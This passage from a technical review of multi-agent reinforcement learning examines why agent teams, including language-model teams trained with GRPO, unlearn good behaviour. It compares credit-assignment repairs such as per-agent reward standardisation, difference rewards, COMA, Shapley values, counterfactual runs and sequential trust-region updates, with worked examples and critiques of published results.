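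The update from one output is $\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\,z$, where $R$ is the attempt's reward and $z$ is the gradient term. If the size of $z$ is unrelated to the reward, the mean squared update is $\mathbb E\|z\|^2$ times $\mathbb E[(R-\mu)^2]/\sigma^2$. Writing $R-\mu$ as $(R-\mu_k)+(\mu_k-\mu)$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb E[(R-\mu)^2]=\sigma_k^2+2(\mu_k-\mu)\,\mathbb E[R-\mu_k]+(\mu_k-\mu)^2=\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2$$

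because $R-\mu_k$ averages zero over the agent's own outputs. Pooling therefore multiplies the agent's mean squared update by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose that seven of eight attempts succeed without a search, and the eighth calls the search agent three times and fails. The group's mean is 0.875 and its variance is 0.109, but the search agent's own mean and variance are both 0. The factor is 0.766/0.109, or 7. Each of the three searches gets an advantage of −2.65, regardless of its quality.

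The repair standardises each agent's rewards with its own statistics:

$$A=\frac{R-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This brings the factor to 1. In the example, the search agent gets an advantage of 0 because it has no successful search to compare with the failed ones. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If every agent acts equally often in every attempt, each agent's own statistics match the group's and the repair changes nothing.

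Feng and colleagues trained a solver and a verifier on maths problems. For questions that required searching, they trained a team of three: a search agent, an answer agent, and a verifier that decides which of the two to call. The table gives the average score over several test sets, with 16 attempts per question.

| Task and model | Weights | GRPO | Per-agent statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | Shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
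| Maths, Qwen3-4B | Separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.2% on search is a relative figure, and three quarters of it comes from the run in the last row, where the team trained with GRPO stopped calling the search agent. The other three search teams gained between 1 and 2.4 points. All eight comparisons favour the repair, but only one involves a breakdown. That comparison is between two trained teams, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is unlearning and how much is failure to learn.

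Pooling can't fully account for the breakdown either. In a group of $N$ attempts, no reward can lie more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, so pooling can multiply the mean squared update by at most $N-1$. The search teams made five attempts per question, which limits this factor to 4 and the typical gradient to twice its normal size. The search agent's gradient norm passed 80 and then became undefined, so much of the growth must have come from $z$. In this paper $z$ includes the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, which can become large when the trainer makes several updates on the same data, as the search task's trainer did. Oversized early updates might have started the ratio's growth.

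In an ablation on the failed configuration, using each agent's own mean but the group's standard deviation raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1. Using the group's mean but each agent's own standard deviation raised it to 42.9, nearly as much as the full repair, even though by the formula this variant keeps the mismatch in means and can enlarge its effect when $\sigma_k$ is small. Feng and colleagues suggest that agents differ more in the spread of their rewards than in the average. Another possibility is that many different changes would have prevented the breakdown, which only repeated runs could settle.

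The repair controls the size of updates but does not identify which agents earned the reward. Feng and colleagues therefore list credit assignment across agents and turns as a remaining source of instability.

### Collapse with no teammate to blame

Agents trained alone also collapse, so a collapse in a team is weak evidence of misattributed credit. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) describes a single PPO learner that controlled a local power network. Its best reward was −8,938, in episode 95. From episode 97 to 115, its rewards were between −1.25 and −1.40 million, and it finished at −22,079 after a partial recovery. The paper gives three plausible causes (an excessive update, an unstable critic, or a clash with the software that corrected infeasible actions) and concludes that the saved records aren't enough to determine which was responsible.

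Steps that are too large given the noise can also hold back a single agent. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several updates on that batch, and then collects another. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) treats all the updates on one batch as a single step. The size of the step depends on how strongly training keeps the new policy close to earlier ones, and the noise depends on how much experience is in the batch.

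Researchers trained a policy to move 512 differently shaped simulated robots. With weak ties to earlier policies, the success rate levelled off early, although the updates and gradients remained large. The policy was moving around a good solution without settling on it. When the researchers reloaded a stalled policy and strengthened the ties, it resumed learning at once and reached the level of policies trained that way from the start. When they weakened the ties for a policy that had done well, its performance dropped to the lower plateau. The policy unlearned good behaviour even though there was only one agent and no question about whose action earned the reward. Tuning the optimizer's learning rate could not make up for ties that were too weak, so lowering it may not be enough when a trainer reuses each batch many times.

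Loss of plasticity is a different explanation, in which the network becomes less able to learn. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) observed PPO agents collapse in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated movement tasks. Before the collapse, more and more neurons in the policy network's last hidden layer stopped responding to the input. In the end the policy chose among its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation.

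PPO's main safeguard, clipping, failed in these runs. PPO clips its objective so that a sampled action stops influencing the update once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction, but the clipping applies to each situation separately. When only one neuron still responds, the output layer receives similar input in every situation, so an update for one situation moves the action probabilities in the others past their limits.

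To test whether the networks could still learn, Moalla and colleagues took saved copies from different points in training and trained each to imitate a randomly initialised network. Copies from around the collapse were much worse at this, and the agents' performance never recovered. Penalising changes in the activity of the hidden layers prevented the collapse in the two Atari games where they examined it most closely. Their networks were small and lacked the normalisation layers that language models have, so how often this happens to a language model is uncertain.

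In language models, practitioners more often report the opposite symptom, entropy collapse, a loss of variety in the model's outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes entropy (a measure of randomness) falling from 0.4 to below 0.05 until all outputs in a group are identical. The guide attributes this to clipping that limits increases and decreases in a token's probability equally. With a limit of 20% per batch, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96, so likely tokens gain the most and alternatives disappear. The guide's first fix is to raise the upper limit to 28%.

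This mechanism can occur without any error in credit, but it can't explain Ben-Gal and Tong's collapses, because their training used no clipping. The guide's description of late collapse fits them better: training is stable for about 80 steps, then fails suddenly because the learning rate stays at its peak while entropy falls. The step-size condition would also suggest this for a policy whose gradient has shrunk. The guide's third failure looks like a collapse but is closer to a standstill, because when every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails, all advantages are zero and the gradient vanishes.

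Changing teammates, like pooled reward statistics, are a cause found only in teams. But a single learner also faces shifting data, because its policy determines what it experiences. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) cites evidence linking stronger shifts of this kind to lost capacity and, in some settings, to collapse. Teammates that change quickly might therefore do lasting damage to an agent's network, as well as making its current policy unsuitable, though none of these single-agent experiments tests that.

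### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy credit | Train copies beside the same teammates, changing only the credit signal | Copies with the noisier signal collapse at lower learning rates |
| Steps too large for the noise | Reload a saved policy and continue with smaller steps or larger batches | Performance recovers |
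| Pooled reward statistics | Compare each agent's reward mean and spread with the group's, then standardise per agent | The mismatch comes before the gradient spikes, and the repair removes them |
| Loss of plasticity | Train saved copies of the network to imitate a random one | Later copies do worse, and smaller steps don't restore performance |
| Entropy collapse | Track the randomness of outputs, then raise the upper clipping limit | Randomness falls before performance does, and the change prevents both |
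| Groups without contrast | Count the groups in which all rewards are equal | The count rises as the gradient vanishes |
| Changed teammates | Test the later policy beside the teammates it had at its peak | It does as well as before |

Most of these tests need saved policies from before and after performance fell, and rewards recorded separately for each agent. The final score alone can't distinguish the causes, and in many cases a successful repair can't either. A lower learning rate helps against noisy credit, and *What Broke & Why* also recommends it against entropy collapse. Making fewer passes over each batch shortens the steps that Beukman and colleagues blame for stagnation, and also delays the loss of plasticity that Moalla and colleagues observed. Several of these explanations could still account for COMA's decline on one StarCraft map, described earlier, because changing the critic's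 structure changed both the noise and what the critic could learn.

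## Which repairs protect good behaviour, and what do they cost?

Optimistic learners protect a good action by giving less weight to bad results. Most other repairs estimate each agent's contribution by comparing the team's score with what it would have been without that agent's action. A good comparison stops teammates' failures from counting against an agent that did its job, but getting the second score requires a simulator, a trained critic or extra runs. Even exact credit doesn't make an update safe when several agents change at once, so some methods restrict the updates instead.

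### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, credit the difference reward to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. It gives agent $i$

$$D_i=G(\mathbf a)-G(\mathbf a_{-i},c_i)$$

where $G$ is the team's score, $\mathbf a_{-i}$ is what the teammates did, and $c_i$ is a default action that replaces the agent's own.

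Suppose three warehouse robots earn 1 point for each parcel they deliver and lose 2 for each one they break. Robot A delivers four parcels, B delivers one and C breaks four, so the team scores −3. The default action is to stay parked.

| Robot | Shared reward | Team's score with this robot parked | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −7 | +4 |
| B | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| C | −3 | +5 | −8 |

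A and B keep positive credit even though the team lost points, because the score records partial success. If the team earned a point only when all three robots did their jobs, C's failure would make the score 0 with or without A. A would then get 0 credit, which neither penalises nor encourages its behaviour.

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so anything the agent does to raise $D_i$ raises the team's score by the same amount. Subtracting this term, like any other baseline, also leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. In the earlier two-agent example, A's gradient term averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and the average is still zero after multiplying the term by an amount that depends only on B.

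This requires teammates to choose without seeing the agent's action. In a chain of language models, everything the later agents write depends on what the first one wrote, so the subtracted score has to come from a run in which they never saw its text.

The average stays the same, but the noise can change a lot. In the two-agent team, B acts well 30% of the time, and the team scores 1 only if both agents act well.

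| Amount subtracted from the score | Average change in A's parameter | Mean squared change | Share of A's good actions that the update penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.048 | 0.0096 | 0% |
| The average score, 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.0142 | 70% |
| The score if A had acted badly | 0.048 | 0.0096 | 0% |
| The score if A had acted well | 0.048 | 0.0384 | 0% |
| The average of those two scores, weighted by A's policy | 0.048 | 0.0250 | 0% |
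| 0.2 if B acts well, otherwise 0 (the least noisy choice) | 0.048 | 0.0077 | 0% |

All the counterfactual scores remove A's penalties for B's failures, but two of them make the updates noisier than subtracting nothing. The choice of default action alone changes the mean squared update by a factor of four. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early work on difference rewards, notes that the default affects how easily agents learn, but sets it to zero for simplicity.

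Counterfactuals help much more in large teams where the reward is the sum of the members' contributions. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* reports that difference rewards are typically far easier to learn from than a shared team reward. In the team of 101 coin-flippers, subtracting the policy-weighted average removes all the noise from the other 100 agents.

### COMA replaces the simulator with a critic

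Computing a difference reward usually takes one extra simulation per agent at each step, and someone has to choose the default action. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, avoids both by asking a joint critic what the agent's other actions would have been worth:

$$A_i=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_x \pi_i(x\mid\tau_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},x)\big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is what the agent has seen and done. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and returns a value for each of this agent's actions. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

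COMA needs access to every agent's actions during training, and a critic that can accurately estimate the value of actions no agent took. In StarCraft battles where each unit could see only its surroundings, Foerster and colleagues found that COMA did better on average than other methods with critics. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole battlefield.

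COMA does worse against newer methods. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO that gives every agent the same advantage. COMA finished behind MAPPO on all 12 battle and robot-movement tasks. On one map, COMA won 1.3% of its battles, while MAPPO won 36.4%.

A smaller experiment suggests why. In a three-agent battle, one agent had a 5% chance of stopping when it should have been fighting. Kim and colleagues measured how far its advantage fell below its teammates' when it stopped. The gap was 0.02 with COMA and, by design, zero with MAPPO's shared advantage. Yet agents trained with COMA won 41% of battles, while those trained with the shared advantage won 54%. COMA was better at telling the agents apart but worse at estimating how well the team would do. It relies on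 the critic's estimate after a single step, while MAPPO's estimator also uses rewards from many later steps.

Kim and colleagues' own estimator combines the two. Its critic $V_i$ averages over agent $i$'s action but takes the teammates' actions into account, and the estimator adds up errors over many steps:

$$A_{i,t}=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\big[r_{t+l}+\gamma V_i(s_{t+l+1},\mathbf a_{-i,t+l+1})-V_i(s_{t+l},\mathbf a_{-i,t+l})\big]$$

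The estimator's setting $\lambda$ controls how much later steps count. The estimator beat MAPPO on all 12 tasks and added at most 6% to training time. The paper's largest gains, however, came from reusing old episodes. On the map 5m_vs_6m, better credit raised the win rate from 3.1% to 8.8%, and this reuse then raised it to 93.7%.

### Shapley values count every subteam

Removing one agent at a time gives misleading credit when agents duplicate each other's work. If two search agents find the same essential document, removing either changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value divides the credit by averaging an agent's contribution over every subteam it could join. In the notation of *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025), agent $i$ gets

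$$\Phi_i=\sum_{\mathcal C\subseteq\mathcal N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|\mathcal C|!\,(|\mathcal N|-|\mathcal C|-1)!}{|\mathcal N|!}\,\big[v(\mathcal C\cup\{i\})-v(\mathcal C)\big]$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the whole team and $v(\mathcal C)$ is what subteam $\mathcal C$ would earn. This is the same as letting the agents join in random order and crediting each with what it adds on arrival. The two search agents each arrive first half the time, so each gets 0.5. The credits always add up to the team's value.

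Suppose a solver answers 40% of questions correctly alone, 70% with a searcher, 50% with a checker and 80% with both. Without the solver, the searcher and checker answer none correctly.

| Order of joining | Searcher adds | Solver adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, solver, checker | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Searcher, checker, solver | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Solver, searcher, checker | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
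| Solver, checker, searcher | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Checker, searcher, solver | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Checker, solver, searcher | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.15** | **0.60** | **0.05** |

Removing one agent at a time would instead give credits of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2 although the team earns only 0.8.

The calculation needs a value for every subteam. A team of three agents has 8 subteams, a team of ten has 1,024 and a team of twenty has about a million. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) samples a few subteams per agent instead, and concludes that four samples are enough. The method achieved the best results of its time on various StarCraft II maps. However, sampling adds noise. In the example, an estimate from four random orders would typically differ from the searcher's 0.15 by 0.075.

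A fair division of credit can also be the wrong signal to train on. Suppose agent 1 has two possible habits, and agent 2 earns 0.5 points alone. With the first habit, agent 1 earns 1 point alone and the two agents earn 0.6 together. With the second, agent 1 earns nothing alone and the two earn 0.8 together. The second habit is better for the team, and its difference reward is higher (0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, against 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1). But the Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55 for the first habit and ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second. An agent trained directly on Shapley values would unlearn the habit that helps the team, because half the weight goes to what the agent earns alone, even though it never works alone.

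### Ignoring teammates that an agent can't affect

When each agent has its own reward, partial reward decoupling learns which teammates' rewards an agent doesn't influence, so that its updates can leave them out. Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, add it to MAPPO. A critic predicts each agent's future reward and assigns a weight $w_{ji}$ to how much agent $i$'s action matters to agent $j$. In the version that worked best, agent $i$ learns from

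$$\sum_j w_{ji}\,r_j$$

instead of the plain sum of rewards. Another version drops agents whose weight is below a small threshold.

In one test, 24 agents in three groups of eight had to reach their goals without colliding. They lost points only for collisions within their own group, and the critic learned to give the other groups weights close to zero. If all the agents' rewards vary equally and independently, leaving out 16 of an agent's 23 teammates removes about 70% of the noise from teammates' rewards.

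With five random seeds per task, the weighted version did best on six of seven tasks, and QMIX did better on the seventh. Kapoor and colleagues also computed gradients from 100 separate batches at several points in training, and found that decoupling mostly avoided MAPPO's spikes in gradient variance. Since noisy steps can undo a working policy, fewer spikes should make training safer, but the researchers didn't test whether agents kept what they had learned.

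The weights can introduce bias. If an action earns its agent 1 point and costs a teammate 2, and the weight for that teammate is 0.3, the agent is credited with a gain of 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 even though the team loses a point. For tasks with only a shared reward, Kapoor and colleagues first divide the return among the agents according to the critic's weights. They describe this form of reward redistribution as a heuristic. In a language-model team working on one answer, most agents affect each other, so few teammates can be left out when calculating an agent's credit.

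### Removing one language model from the team

With language models, the simplest way to measure an agent's contribution is to run the team without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* does this with two agents. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the question without the Thinker's help. The Thinker's credit is

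$$\Delta=R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\text{solo}}$$

The Solver's own signal mixes its joint and solo scores, because the team can't answer at all without it.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that subtracting the solo run's score leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the solo run doesn't use the Thinker's text. But for the same reason, the solo score carries no information about which of the Thinker's messages was better. Suppose all four attempts at a problem succeed, and two of the four solo runs also succeed. Subtracting the solo scores gives credits of 0, 0, 1 and 1. GRPO's standardising then gives two of the messages an advantage of −1 and the other two +1, purely because of runs that didn't use them. A shared reward would have given all four an advantage of zero.

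The solo score could still reduce noise in a plain policy gradient, which doesn't subtract the group's average. The paper gives a condition for this. If answers score 1 or 0, the condition holds when the best fixed baseline is at least 0.5, which roughly means the team succeeds at least half the time.

With GRPO, CCPO beat shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. These are single runs, and the largest gain is 11 problems out of 500. Given how the Thinker's credit works, the gains may have come from the Solver's mixed signal, or from chance. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, CCPO scored 1.4 points higher than shared reward with one model and 2.6 points lower with another. The comparisons also don't account for the computation used by the extra solo runs.

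The study does not directly test whether the models kept their earlier skills, but it reports scores for the untrained pairs. In 18 comparisons under GRPO, shared reward ended below the untrained score three times and CCPO once. Each had one large drop on AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where one model fell from 32.5% to 20% under shared reward and another fell from 55% to 45% under CCPO. With so few problems, neither drop is strong evidence about which signal protects earlier skills.

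*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a planner that hands out subtasks to workers, all running on the same model. Its method, SHARP, masks one worker's contribution and checks whether the team still gets the right answer. Although the name refers to Shapley values, this is a difference reward for one missing agent. The planner gets the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. A worker's total reward is

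$$0.9\,R+0.9\,\big(R-R_{\text{without worker}}\big)+0.1\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards valid tool calls. SHARP then standardises each agent's rewards separately, much as *Dr. MAS* does.

Excluding the tool reward, a worker that made no difference to a success still gets 0.9, half the reward of a worker the team needed to succeed. The masking also leaves the rest of the team's work in place, so if the planner chose later steps in response to the worker's output, those steps still reflect it. The subtraction may then no longer leave the average gradient unchanged.

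SHARP averaged 32.56% over four question sets, compared with 30.81% for MATPO, the best earlier method, which gives every agent the same reward. That is a relative gain of 5.7%. The paper's larger headline gains, 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over multi-agent systems, are relative to averages of several baselines, some of them untrained. On one question set, SHARP rose steadily from 27.53% to 33.70% over 180 training steps, while the two trained alternatives fluctuated. This steadiness is the most relevant result here, though it doesn't show that the alternatives permanently lost anything.

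The researchers measured retention with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The untrained system scored 93.04%, MATPO 94.00% and SHARP 94.65%. Because training with a shared reward caused no forgetting either, the results can't show that better credit prevents it. MMLU also measures general knowledge, not teamwork the agents had already learned.

The extra runs roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team wrote about 9% less text per question.

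Even a perfect comparison of the team's scores with and without a worker can assign the wrong credit if the scoring is wrong. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team answered accordingly. Without the worker, the team answered "Democratic-Republican". For the worker to count as harmful, the answer key must have listed that anachronism as correct, so training would have penalised the worker for being right.

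### When several correct updates add up to a bad one

Agents can damage a team even if each one's credit is exact. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two agents each choose a number and the team earns the product. Their choices vary randomly around averages of −0.25 and 0.25. The first agent would do better with a higher number, because its partner's is usually positive. The second would do better with a lower one, because its partner's is usually negative. If the training rule lets each agent move its average by up to 1, the results are:

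| Update | First agent's average | Second agent's average | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Both move at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| First agent moves, then the second responds | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.94 |

Either move alone would have helped. HATRPO and HAPPO, two methods from the same paper, therefore update the agents one at a time in random order, and each agent takes account of the changes already made. For a new joint policy $\bar\pi$, Kuba and colleagues prove that

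$$J(\bar\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)+\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L_m-C\,D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_m,\bar\pi_m)\Big],\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $L_m$ is the gain that the current advantages predict from agent $m$'s change, given the earlier changes. $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's policy moves in the situation where it moves most. An agent can always make its term zero by keeping its policy unchanged. If each agent changes its policy only when its term is positive, the team never gets worse.

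The guarantee assumes a shared reward, finite numbers of states and actions, policies that keep every action possible, and exactly known advantages. It also requires tiny steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, $C$ is 39,600, so an expected gain of 0.01 would justify a policy change of only 0.00000025 on this measure. In practice, HATRPO limits the average change instead, and HAPPO uses PPO's clipping. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that both practical versions fit a more general theory with its own guarantees. But when agents estimate their advantages from noisy team scores, a single update can still make the team worse.

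Kuba and colleagues report that both methods beat MAPPO and MADDPG on all the StarCraft II and robot-movement tasks they tested. The methods also let each agent have its own weights, which matters when agents need to behave differently. In one of the paper's examples, half the agents must choose 0 and the other half 1. Ten agents with one shared policy can get at most 1/512 of the reward that agents with separate policies can.

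The drawback is that agents have to update in turn. A team that never gets worse can still get stuck, because when two agents both play b in the penalty game, neither gains by switching actions alone.

### When nobody sees the helpful act

Credit is harder to assign when agents can't observe the action that helped them. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies this in a small task where two agents on a 4 × 4 grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its door, and both agents get 1 more point if both doors are opened. To get the extra point, the first agent has to drop the key after using it, but the second can't tell whether someone left the key there or it had been there all along.

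Dropping the key benefits an agent only if its partner has learned to use it. If the partner opens its door 10% of the time, dropping the key is worth at most 0.1 to the agent. By dropping it too early, the agent can lose its own reward of 0.5.

With all nine methods that Malenfant and Richards tried, agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. The methods included COMA, MAPPO, QMIX, Sunehag and colleagues' additive method and plain policy gradient. MAPPO's agents learned to open their own doors and then almost never dropped the key. With the four methods that combine the agents' values, agents sometimes dropped the key at first but never did by the end. Those agents unlearned an action the team needed, though they had never learned a reliable policy that used it.

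Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Telling them their own last action helped, but only with plain policy gradient. The policy gradient agents also had a memory, so they could now connect the reward with having dropped the key earlier. The order of events mattered, since agents that saw their last eight actions in shuffled order almost never succeeded. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed with the last action added. Malenfant and Richards suspect that PPO's clipping may be part of MAPPO's problem, but they haven't established the cause.

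A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door sped up learning, but a penalty for holding on to it seemed to make agents avoid the key altogether. Delayed penalties can similarly make agents unlearn the correct steps they took before a mistake.

The policy-gradient agents that succeeded did so erratically, so Malenfant and Richards derived a correction. From one agent's point of view, the value of the collective reward keeps changing because its partner is still learning. The full correction estimates this effect using the partner's policy. A simpler version, self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy and adds a term of roughly this form to the usual gradient:

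$$\frac{\nabla_{\theta_i}J_c}{H(\pi_i)}$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected collective reward, and $H(\pi_i)$ is the entropy of the agent's policy at the final step. The printed formula divides by the average log-probability, which is the negative of the entropy and would reverse the sign. The term gives the collective reward more weight as the agent becomes more certain of its actions, so raising that reward might have a similar effect.

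Over 26,000 episodes, agents with and without the correction reached fairly high success rates, but the rates varied less with self-correction than without it or with LOLA, an earlier method that needs access to the partner's policy. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the correction, the agents competed for the key and stopped leaving it for each other.

Self-correction requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is individual and which is collective. When a team of language models gets one score for one answer, the reward isn't divided this way.
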